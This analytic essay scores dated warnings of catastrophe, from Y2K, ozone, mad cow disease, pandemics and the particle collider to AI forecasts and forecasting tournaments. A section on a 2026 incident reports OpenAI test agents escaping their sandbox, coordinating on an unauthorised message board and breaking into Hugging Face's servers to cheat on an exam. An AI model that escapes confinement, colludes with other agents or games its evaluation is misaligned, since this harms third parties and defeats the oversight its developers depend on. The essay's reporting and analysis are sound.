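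In *The Y2K scare*, the economist John Quiggin (2004) argues that the case for the Y2K repairs looks weak when compared with what happened to those who prepared late or did little. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, most eastern European countries did almost nothing, and many small firms everywhere waited to see what broke. A British business group advised travellers to stay out of Italy and Germany for five weeks. None of these places suffered a serious breakdown. Quiggin concludes that governments and companies wasted most of the money, and that except in a few critical systems, they should have waited and fixed faults as they appeared.

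The people who did the repairs defend them on several grounds. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), sponsored by the United Nations, accepted that late starters seemed to have done as well as early ones, but argued that the early starters had made the job easier. The cost of repairing a line of code fell from between $1 and $2 in 1996 to a few cents, because programmers had written tools that automated most of the work. Suppliers also corrected their products for all their customers at once. The Senate committee adds that many organisations switched to manual operation or set their clocks back.

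Quiggin answers that if countries could rely on repairs made elsewhere, Australia should have done so too. That may be good advice for Australia, but not every country can follow it, because someone has to make the repairs first. And if countries did benefit from each other's repairs, comparing them shows only the value of doing more once others have acted, not what would have happened if nobody had repaired anything.

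Italy is also a weaker example than it looks, because it spent $97 per telephone line in 1999, compared with $195 in the United States. Telephone lines served as a rough measure of how many computers a country had. The gap over the whole decade was probably wider, because the Americans had started earlier. Bulgaria, which spent $2 per line, is a better example of a country that did very little.

Two other pieces of evidence suggest that the danger was smaller than most people feared. First, analysts in early 1999 expected 2% to 3% of embedded chips to fail, but tests later that year pointed to 0.001%. Second, the consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of all failures would come during 1999, when many organisations began their 2000 financial year. More than 70% of companies reported faults before the rollover, yet the public noticed almost none of them. Quiggin was arguing in print by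 September 1999 that the bug might never cause harm.

His advice to wait for failures works when a failure is obvious. When Godiva's cash registers in New York stopped working, the shop had them running again within three hours. But in the British hospitals, the software kept producing plausible results, so nobody knew it needed fixing. In a comment on Quiggin's later essay *Y2K*, an engineer who worked on laboratory systems at the time recalled finding faults that could have affected a company serving millions of patients.

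The repairs therefore prevented many local failures and probably some dangerous ones, but there is little evidence that they averted a general collapse. Yardeni and Yourdon both knew about the repairs and predicted that there wouldn't be enough time to finish them, so they can't claim that their predictions failed because people acted on their warnings. American spending on repairs had been about $30 billion a year since 1997, and it stayed near that level after Yardeni spoke.

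In his *Jan 1, 2000 Assessment of the Y2K Situation*, Yourdon compared his preparations to car insurance and did not apologise for them. That is a fair defence of storing tinned food, which makes sense even if the danger is unlikely, but it doesn't excuse his claim that the government would certainly fall. By May he was saying that he had been wrong.

Quiggin blames incentives for much of the overspending on Y2K. Managers who recommended waiting would save some money if all went well, but they risked blame and perhaps a lawsuit if anything broke. If they repaired everything and nothing broke, they could credit the repairs. Few people wanted to find out afterwards whether the repairs had been necessary, and Australia's official account of its A$12 billion effort was only 17 pages long.

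### Ozone

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Ozone blocks most of the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn and skin cancer. CFCs are too stable to break down near the ground, so they drift upwards for years until strong ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine. A chlorine atom then takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and passes it to a loose oxygen atom. Because this leaves the chlorine unchanged, one atom can repeat the process and destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

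The paper gave no deadline, so its warning gets no outcome label. It also did not predict the worst of the damage, which occurred over Antarctica. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by roughly a third. Ice clouds that form in the polar cold had sped up the reactions that destroy ozone. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and then tightened it until it banned almost all production of CFCs.

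We can't observe a world without the Montreal Protocol, so the third test has to rely on a simulation. In 2009 a team led by Paul Newman of NASA simulated a world in which CFC production had kept growing by 3% a year. In the simulation, 17% of the world's ozone was gone by 2020 compared with 1980, and two-thirds was gone by 2065. The 2065 figure probably overstates the loss people would have allowed, because it assumes that nobody would have acted even as sunburn became much quicker. But the damage would be small only if the simulation's chemistry were badly wrong.

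Scientists could also check the chemistry behind the ozone warning against measurements. In 1987 a research aircraft flew into the Antarctic ozone hole and found that chlorine monoxide, which forms when chlorine reacts with ozone, rose sharply where ozone fell. After 2012, monitoring stations found that one of the banned gases was declining more slowly than it should have been. Researchers traced much of the excess to eastern China, and emissions dropped again after the authorities cracked down. This shows that the ban was controlling the gas. Defenders of the Y2K repairs can cite many faults found in time, but they have no comparable estimate of the total harm avoided.

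### Mad cow disease

In March 1996 the British government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease, variant CJD, from cattle with "mad cow disease". Nobody knew how many people had caught it or how long it took to develop, so the estimates were extremely wide. In 2000 a team led by the epidemiologist Azra Ghani estimated that Britain would eventually have between 63 and 136,000 cases. Two years later Neil Ferguson and colleagues estimated that infected beef would cause between 50 and 50,000 further deaths by 2080.

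Variant CJD has killed 178 people in Britain, with a peak of 28 deaths in 2000. About 75 of them died after 2001, so Ferguson's range of 50 to 50,000 future deaths has held so far, near its lower end. Headlines featured the 50,000, but it was the upper limit of the range, not a prediction that 50,000 people would die. A range that wide can hardly be wrong, but it gives a health minister little help.

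Safety measures can't explain why the toll was so far below the upper estimates, because the modellers already knew that Britain had banned the most dangerous cattle tissue from food in 1989. More deaths may still come, since a study of stored appendixes suggested that about one Briton in 2,000 carries the abnormal protein. Most carriers will probably never fall ill, but the estimate's deadline is 2080, so technically it hasn't yet been proved wrong.

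### Pandemic flu and Bill Gates

On 29 September 2005, David Nabarro, whom the United Nations had just put in charge of its response to bird flu, said that a flu pandemic could kill between 5 million and 150 million people. The upper figure is in line with the worst precedent, the 1918 pandemic, which killed perhaps 50 million out of 1.8 billion people. The same share of the 2005 population would have been about 180 million. The next day, the WHO distanced itself from his range and repeated its own estimate of 2 million to 7.4 million, based on the milder pandemic of 1957.

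The bird flu virus that worried Nabarro killed fewer than 500 people over the next twenty years, by the official count. A different flu virus caused a pandemic in 2009. Researchers later estimated that it killed between 150,000 and 575,000 people in its first year. Even the upper figure is far below Nabarro's minimum. He set no deadline, so a worse flu pandemic could still prove him right.

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates said in a 2015 talk that if anything killed more than 10 million people in the next few decades, it would most likely be a highly infectious virus rather than a war. He also said the world was not ready. The WHO later estimated that Covid-19 caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, including those that official tallies missed. Uncertainty about the virus's origin left the Rees–Pinker bet in dispute, but it doesn't affect Gates's prediction because he never said where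 the virus would come from.

His warning was accurate about the kind of disaster and the lack of preparation, but "the next few decades" is too vague to count as a deadline. Expecting another pandemic also took no special foresight after four flu pandemics in a hundred years. In 2017 he was more specific, telling a security conference that epidemiologists saw a reasonable probability, within 10 to 15 years, of an outbreak that could kill more than 30 million people in less than a year. By the WHO's figures, Covid-19 did not kill that many people in a year, and the period runs until 2032.

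### The Large Hadron Collider

In March 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho asked an American court to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, from starting up. They argued that its collisions might create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth, or a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that would convert everything it touched into more of itself. The case is useful because physicists could check the fear against evidence before the collider started. It doesn't belong in a tally of famous people's predictions, though, because neither man was widely known and they said only that a disaster could happen.

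CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, published a safety review that year. It relied mainly on cosmic rays, particles from space that have struck the Earth for billions of years. Two protons that collide head-on in the collider have a combined energy of up to 14 trillion electronvolts. A cosmic ray hitting a proton at rest needs about 10¹⁷ electronvolts to produce an equally violent collision, and astronomers have recorded rays a thousand times more energetic than that. By the review's estimate, cosmic rays have already produced at least 100,000 times as many such collisions on Earth as the collider's whole programme would.

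Critics of this argument pointed out that whatever a cosmic ray creates keeps moving at nearly the speed of light and might pass harmlessly through the Earth, whereas a black hole from the collider could be slow enough to stay. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered that white dwarfs, the dense remains of dead stars, would stop even a fast black hole. Cosmic rays strike white dwarfs too, and many white dwarfs have survived for billions of years. Theory also predicts that such small black holes would evaporate at once, but the white dwarf argument holds even if they don't.

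The Earth's survival alone is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be left to record its end. The survival of white dwarfs is stronger evidence, because people could see if those stars had disappeared. There is no similar natural experiment for testing fears of extinction from nanotechnology.

High-energy collisions at the Large Hadron Collider began in 2010 and reached 13.6 trillion electronvolts in 2022. They have not destroyed the Earth, though this adds little to the earlier evidence from the survival of white dwarfs.

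Warnings without a deadline appear in the table with what happened but get no outcome label.

| Warning or forecast | Event and deadline | Stated confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molina and Rowland, 1974 | CFCs destroy ozone; no deadline | Flat statement | No label; ozone fell until governments banned CFCs |
| Yourdon, March 1998 | American cities in ruins and the government fails in January 2000 | "Period" | Failed |
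| Yardeni, July 1998 | Severe global recession from about late 1999 | 70% | Did not happen; Brier score 0.49 |
| US Commerce Department, 1999 | No more than a transient effect on growth | "Best judgment" | Came true |
| Ferguson and colleagues, 2002 | 50 to 50,000 more British deaths from infected beef by 2080 | 95% range | Still open; about 75 so far |
| Nabarro, 2005 | Flu pandemic kills 5 million to 150 million; no deadline | "Could" | No label; the 2009 pandemic killed under 600,000 |
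| Wagner and Sancho, 2008 | Collider destroys the Earth; no deadline | "Could" | No label; has not happened |
| Gates, 2015 | A virus is the likeliest cause of 10 million deaths in "the next few decades" | "Most likely" | No label; Covid-19 killed about 15 million in two years |
| Gates, 2017 | Outbreak that could kill over 30 million in a year, by 2032 | "Reasonable probability" | Still open |

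## How have prominent people's dated warnings about AI turned out so far?

Unlike the fixed date of the year 2000 bug, most deadlines in warnings about AI have not yet passed. The warnings are also hard to score because one sentence can contain several claims. Someone who warns that AI could help terrorists make a virus within three years may mean that the software will be good enough, that somebody will infect people with its help, or that millions will die.

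These claims concern a capability, an incident and a catastrophe, which need different tests. Researchers can measure a capability by giving the software to volunteers, even if nobody misuses it. An incident must actually harm someone, though the harm may be limited. A catastrophe means mass death, or damage from which a society cannot soon recover.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that by 2030 AI can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, a 20% chance that someone then releases one, and a 5% chance that the release kills millions. The chance of catastrophe is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.5%. A person who holds these estimates expects 2030 to pass without millions of deaths, so that outcome would be almost no evidence against the estimates. Even if tests proved that AI had the capability, the chance of catastrophe would rise only to 1%.

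### What AI would be able to do

Critics often mock Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, for a prediction he may never have made. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a Life magazine article about a robot, Darrach (1970) quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person "in from three to eight years", or by 1978. The machine would reach genius level within months, and a few months later "its powers will be incalculable." Darrach also quoted Minsky as fearing that people who lost control to computers might never regain it, and as saying, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

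No such machine existed in 1978, and *Marvin Minsky*, an entry on Boys Who Cried AI, a website that collects failed AI predictions, counts the quotation as a failure. But Minsky denied the words when he saw them in print and wrote a long rebuttal, according to Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down early AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy. Decades later, Minsky still called the quotation "made up". Darrach also misspelled the name of the robot, Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He wrote that the robot could explore the Moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, one of its builders, said Darrach had described demonstrations that never took place.

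Minsky denied the quotation, but he had been optimistic about AI. In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Still, a generation is much longer than three to eight years, and Darrach seems to have exaggerated the whole field's optimism. He reported that many researchers asked for 15 years, but in a survey of 67 computer scientists two years after his article, only 27% expected human-level machines within 20 years, and 42% thought they would take more than 50. A magazine report from the period is normally good enough evidence that somebody said something, but Minsky disowned this quotation at once and Darrach made many other mistakes, so it gets no outcome label.

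In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) told a NASA-sponsored symposium that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence. He added, "Shortly after, the human era will be ended." He knew that AI enthusiasts had already spent thirty years promising results within thirty years, so he also gave calendar dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

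Vinge's forecast is still open until the end of 2030. He gave calendar dates specifically to remove the ambiguity in "thirty years", so they should take precedence. *Vernor Vinge*, from Boys Who Cried AI, treats the forecast as expired in 2023 because thirty years had passed, which is a fair reading of the opening sentence of Vinge's paper. If superhuman AI arrives in 2029, it will be six years later than that sentence predicted but still within his calendar dates.

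Judging Vinge's forecast requires a threshold for superhuman intelligence. Vinge quotes one from the mathematician I. J. Good, who defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. By late 2026, AI had overtaken leading experts at some kinds of intellectual work, but not all. The forecast fails if no system meets Good's standard by the end of 2030, unless superhuman intelligence has arrived by another route Vinge allowed, such as biology or a close link between brains and computers.

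He also predicted that the human era would end "shortly after" the arrival of superhuman intelligence, with extinction as only one possibility. He gave no other date, so this prediction cannot fail until such an intelligence exists.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gave a much shorter deadline. He told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that his company had spent six months studying whether AI could help people misuse biology. Some steps in making a biological weapon require expert knowledge that is not in textbooks or on Google. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he said AI systems could already supply some of those steps, "incompletely and unreliably". He extrapolated to a "substantial risk" that within two to three years they would "fill in all the missing pieces", unless developers put guardrails in place. He left out that condition when he spoke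 the sentence at the hearing, as quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*.

Amodei predicted that by July 2026 more people would be able to carry out a large biological attack, not that anyone would do so. No such attack has come to light, but that neither confirms nor refutes his prediction.

The developers' own findings are better evidence. In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, saying it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. In one company trial, people who used the model to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high as people who had only the internet. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, two years after the hearing, though it said it had no definitive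 proof that the agent could help a novice do severe harm.

Building a virus takes more than a good written plan, however. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks like those needed to build a virus. Those who could use AI were no more likely to complete the core tasks than those who had only the internet. Models have improved since then, so the trial doesn't show what they could do by Amodei's deadline. The fairest label for his prediction is "disputed", because AI did become more helpful at about the pace he expected, but nobody has shown publicly that it could supply every missing piece.

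Developers now train their public models to refuse dangerous requests, and they also run filters that block such requests. The absence of attacks is therefore as hard to interpret as the absence of major Y2K computer failures at the start of 2000. With AI, though, researchers can test a model with its safeguards switched off.

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, predicted in 2025 that "really dangerous AI capabilities" would arrive that year, meaning capabilities that could cause billions of dollars of damage or hundreds of deaths. Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection that scores such forecasts, marks his as "likely false" because she saw no strong indication that it was true. That verdict seems too firm. Two leading developers could not rule out that AI in 2025 could help an amateur make a biological weapon. If it could, Brundage was right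 even if nobody died, so his prediction is also "disputed".

### What harm AI would do

In November 2014 Elon Musk, who had invested in the AI company DeepMind, wrote that "the risk of something seriously dangerous happening" was "in the five year timeframe", adding "10 years at most". He said he did not mean narrow AI, which does a single task. The words come from an email that the website Edge.org published by mistake and soon removed, according to SlashGear's *Elon Musk's Private Warning On AI*. Musk's spokesperson confirmed that he wrote it. *Elon Musk thinks robots could turn on us* (Benson, 2014), a news agency report, turned the comment into a headline about robots within five years, although Musk had not mentioned robots. The headline also omitted his ten-year limit.

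The sentence can mean that the danger would begin within five years or that something dangerous would happen by then. Musk also did not say what would count as dangerous. In *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, an online discussion that began within days, one reader would have counted a flood of new drugs designed with AI, the loss of 10% of jobs, or software that could pass the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. Another replied that policymakers could handle such problems in the ordinary way, and that the real issue was software escaping its makers' control. Musk's prediction was almost certain to be right on the loosest of these readings.

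The prediction failed, since "ten years at most" ran out in November 2024. By then people had used AI for fraud, propaganda and fake pornography. But his email was about companies losing control of superintelligent software, and no general AI system had done anything that most people would call seriously dangerous in that sense.

Warnings about the 2024 elections came closer. In June 2023 Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive, said on CNBC that those elections would be "a mess" because social media companies were not protecting people from false AI-generated material. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum published a survey in which experts ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. The Forum cited AI and the elections as reasons.

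Some of what they feared did happen. That January, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a phone call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. Biden won the primary anyway, and regulators fined the consultant behind the call $6 million.

Researchers who looked for wider effects found little. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University examined 78 cases of AI use in that year's elections. In half of them, nobody had meant to deceive, as when a candidate used AI to translate a speech. They judged that the deceptive content in the other half would have cost little to produce without AI. The Alan Turing Institute in London counted 27 pieces of AI-generated content that went viral during the British, French and European Parliament elections, and found no evidence that they changed a result. Meta reported that AI-generated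 content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during the major elections.

These studies are limited because researchers can't see what people forward to each other in private, and Meta was assessing its own platforms. It is also nearly impossible to measure how a single fake changes votes, or how much the existence of fakes makes people doubt genuine recordings. But if deepfakes had plainly decided an election, that would have been hard to miss, and nobody has identified a case. Schmidt's warning was "partly true", though there is no threshold for what counts as "a mess".

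Amodei's other well-known forecast, which he gave to the news site Axios in May 2025, was that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years, or by May 2030 at the latest. HRD America reported that American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, so the predicted rise had not appeared after a year and a half. There are signs of the predicted loss of entry-level jobs. In August 2026 the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. That gap is large but far from half, and the researchers found no widespread displacement of workers.

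The government's monthly figures will settle the unemployment part of Amodei's forecast. The part about entry-level office jobs is vaguer because no official statistic counts them, and anyone scoring it in 2030 could choose a definition that gives the answer they want. Agreeing now to use the measure from Brynjolfsson and colleagues would be a reasonable way to prevent that. Scorers will also have to consider what caused any rise in unemployment. American unemployment reached 10% in 2009 and went well above it in 2020, and AI caused neither rise. A similar recession before 2030 would make Amodei look right even if the cause wasn't the one he gave, as the pandemic did for Roubini and Rosa. And because he said "could", his forecast can't be proved wrong outright, even if what he warned about doesn't happen.

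### Whether a catastrophe would follow

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work that underlies modern AI, told BBC radio in December 2024 that there was a 10% to 20% chance of AI leading to human extinction within about thirty years. This forecast can be scored only if people are still here in the mid-2050s, in which case its Brier score will be between 0.01 and 0.04.

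The two years since Hinton's warning provide almost no evidence about whether he is right. If the risk were spread evenly, his upper figure of 20% over thirty years would mean about a 1.5% chance of catastrophe in the first two. Two years without one are 0.986 times as likely under that figure as under a 1% risk for the whole period, a ratio too close to 1 to change anyone's mind. Even this overstates the evidence, because Hinton is mainly worried about machines more intelligent than people, so he would put most of the risk later.

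In the same interview, Hinton said most experts expected AI to become smarter than people, probably within the next twenty years. Whether that happens will be an earlier and more useful check on his estimate. The estimate will look too high if it does happen and decades then pass without disaster, but if it never happens, his reason for worrying will not have been tested.

Others have been much less guarded. In 2025 David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, wrote that "the real AI is coming" in about five years. He thought it would lead to human extinction, "probably within a few years of its development", and at best to near-total unemployment. Human survival to 2040 would count heavily against his forecast if the AI he meant had arrived on time, but it would count very little against Hinton's.

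Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, set a deadline for action instead. In 2025 he wrote that humanity had "about a year or two left" to decide whether to replace itself with machines. Taylor lists this under 2027. Aguirre didn't say when the replacement would be complete, so his statement, like then-Prince Charles's 100-month deadline, gets no outcome label.

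Aguirre will have underestimated the time available if governments reach 2030 without having decided anything and then agree to limits that work. In 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI development, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*. They were asking for the means to make a decision, which is still far from governments making one.

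### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The incident in that title is the closest so far to what many AI researchers had feared. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, on a difficult hacking exam. It had reduced the agents' safeguards to see what the agents could do. Some of them got out of the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

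For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) went through OpenAI's records, mostly on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone had set up an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks. The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the exam was marked so they could cheat to pass it.

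The journalist Sam Sabin reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026) that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's own network. OpenAI staff had noticed the message board in May, and they let the tests continue when a security alert went off in late June. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents gained nothing from their efforts because the exam was marked more simply than they believed. The company said the events did not affect its customers' data.

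Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* described it as the first publicly known case in which AI agents had planned and carried out such an attack by themselves. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

Several earlier warnings describe something like the intrusion, but none of the dated ones fits it. Musk's is the closest in content, because he doubted that companies could stop a bad AI from "escaping into the Internet". But the attack came twenty months after his ten-year limit, and the agents were not the superintelligences he had in mind. A generous scorer could move his prediction from "failed" to "late". Amodei got the timing right. He told the Senate that AI might be misused "on a grand scale" in cybersecurity within two to three years, and the attack took place about two weeks before the three years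 ended. But he meant misuse by people, and nobody told these agents to attack Hugging Face. He also mentioned the difficulty of controlling autonomous systems, but as a long-term risk with no date.

Vinge had argued in 1993 that confining a superhuman AI was "intrinsically impractical". He imagined a machine that thinks so fast that it can talk its keepers into setting it free. The agents found flaws in software instead, and Vinge gave no date. People who expected AI to break out of its confines were right about that, but they get no credit for predicting when. With this many warnings, and wording as loose as Musk's, somebody will always be able to find one that seems to have predicted a given event.

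OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", and so did Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), which referred to the danger to hospitals, banks and power companies. An article on the news site Common Dreams connected the incident to the extinction warnings made by Hinton and others.

How strongly the intrusion supports those warnings depends on how likely it was even if AI never causes a catastrophe. Suppose a person gives catastrophe a 10% chance. They think an intrusion like this was 90% likely to happen by now if a catastrophe is coming, and 60% likely if none is, because companies that test powerful hacking software under reduced safeguards will sometimes lose control of it. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so they should move from 10% to about 14%. Someone who also started at 10%, but had been confident that AI would never attack anyone unless told to,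 might have put the second figure at 10% instead of 60%. Their ratio is 9, so they should move to 50%. These numbers are only illustrations, but they show how the same event can change one informed person's estimate much more than another's.

The small scale of the damage is also weak evidence. In Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander criticised the economist Tyler Cowen for taking comfort from it, comparing this to a patient who learns he has cancer and is reassured because his first symptom is only a mild cough. Alexander argued that a mild first case shows that the danger is real but is little help in predicting how bad later cases will be.

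That is partly right, but doctors know how cancer progresses because they have watched it in millions of patients. Nobody has watched AI incidents progress to anything, so the comparison is partly circular. Alexander's better point is that hacking is already known to do great harm and AI keeps improving, so it is reasonable to expect a more damaging attack. That doesn't establish that an attack would threaten human survival. AI systems would also have to do physical harm on a huge scale and keep going after people tried to shut them down. The agents in July were trying to pass an exam, and OpenAI was able to stop them once it noticed.

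OpenAI didn't notice until 19 July, though, about a week after the attack on Hugging Face. It also found that its training had sometimes rewarded similar cheating. It has since isolated its tests more strictly and delayed some of its work on new models. The case for expecting a catastrophe will become stronger if later incidents do more damage and take longer to discover, even though companies have been warned.

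The table uses "incident" for any actual harm short of catastrophe, including lost jobs.

| Warning | Type of claim | Event and deadline | Stated confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minsky, 1970, as quoted in Life | Capability | Machine as intelligent as an average person by 1978 | Flat "will" | No label; he denied saying it, and no such machine appeared |
| Vinge, 1993 | Capability | Superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | "Surprised" otherwise | Still open |
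| Musk, 2014 | Incident | "Something seriously dangerous" by November 2024 | "At most" | Failed; late by twenty months if the Hugging Face intrusion counts |
| Schmidt, 2023 | Incident | AI fakes make the 2024 elections "a mess" | Flat statement | Partly true |
| Amodei, July 2023 | Capability | AI can supply every missing step for a biological weapon by July 2026, without guardrails | "Substantial risk" | Disputed; no known large attack |
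| Hinton, 2024 | Catastrophe | Human extinction within about thirty years | 10% to 20% | Still open |
| Brundage, 2025 | Capability | AI that could kill hundreds or do billions in damage by the end of 2025 | "Seems to be" | Disputed |
| Amodei, May 2025 | Incident | Half of entry-level office jobs gone and unemployment at 10% to 20% by May 2030 | "Could" | Still open |
| Krueger, 2025 | Catastrophe | Extinction within a few years of "real AI", itself due around 2030 | "Probably" | Still open |
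| Aguirre, 2025 | Deadline for action | Humanity decides by about 2027 whether machines replace it | Flat statement | No label; he gave no date for the harm |

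## Have forecasts of AI progress been too fast or too slow?

Most people who warn of an AI catastrophe, including Hinton and Krueger, start from a forecast that AI will soon match or surpass human abilities. Anyone can check that forecast years before we know whether the catastrophe will happen. If AI keeps falling behind such forecasts, the warnings lose one of their main supports. If it meets or exceeds them, sceptics have one less reason to dismiss the warnings.

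Researchers often measure progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems used to score AI systems. A forecast of a benchmark score includes a number and a date, so it is much easier to judge than a claim that something "dangerous" will happen.

### A tournament held before ChatGPT

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. The organisers offered money for persuasive arguments, but neither group changed the other's views much in four months of discussion, according to *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger,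 Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025).

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities the two groups had assigned to four AI results that occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
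| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups gave each of these results less than a 50% chance. The experts were less wrong, giving each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, the combined likelihood ratio would be about 65 in the experts' favour. But all four largely reflect the same surprise, that language models improved very quickly, so the real ratio is probably much closer to 4.

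Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. Experts did worse than superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. Experts expected faster technical change than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. Their better AI forecasts may therefore partly reflect a general optimism about technology.

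Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly.

The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between people's accuracy on the early questions and their estimates of long-term risks. Early accuracy therefore did not show whose risk estimates to trust, though the organisers had hoped it would.

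People who are worried about AI and people who aren't may still differ in how reliable they are about extinction. According to a finding quoted in the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the people most and least concerned about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators. If both groups expect much the same from the next few years, we can't use what happens in those years to tell which group is right about 2100.

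The extinction estimates are also shaky. When the organisers asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, the answers were about a million times lower. The experts weren't a neutral sample. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and the movement has long treated AI as a major danger.

Other questions in the tournament resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that there is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

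### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, checked whether people who expect AI to transform the world soon overestimate its progress from year to year. It used a survey in which 421 people predicted what AI would do by the end of 2025. Most had heard about the survey on social media or through an AI newsletter. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction.

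| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard maths problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software faults to repair | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, problems from hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks, where 1 matches a human expert | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
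| Americans who call computers or technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Respondents forecast the benchmarks well, and when they missed, their forecasts were more often too low than too high. They could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Their ranges were fairly well calibrated for the benchmarks, where between 70% and 87% contained the result, but only 58% did for revenue.

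Respondents were worse at predicting danger. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high" in 2025, which it did. Epoch AI notes that many respondents had doubted the models could meaningfully help people without expertise.

People who expected machines to surpass humans by 2030 forecast results on the AI research benchmarks about as accurately as people who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but the gap was small enough to be due to chance. As in the tournament, people with very different long-term views were about equally accurate over a year or two.

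Forecasts for 2026 have mostly been too slow. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd estimates that what they said would happen in 6 months usually took 6 to 18.

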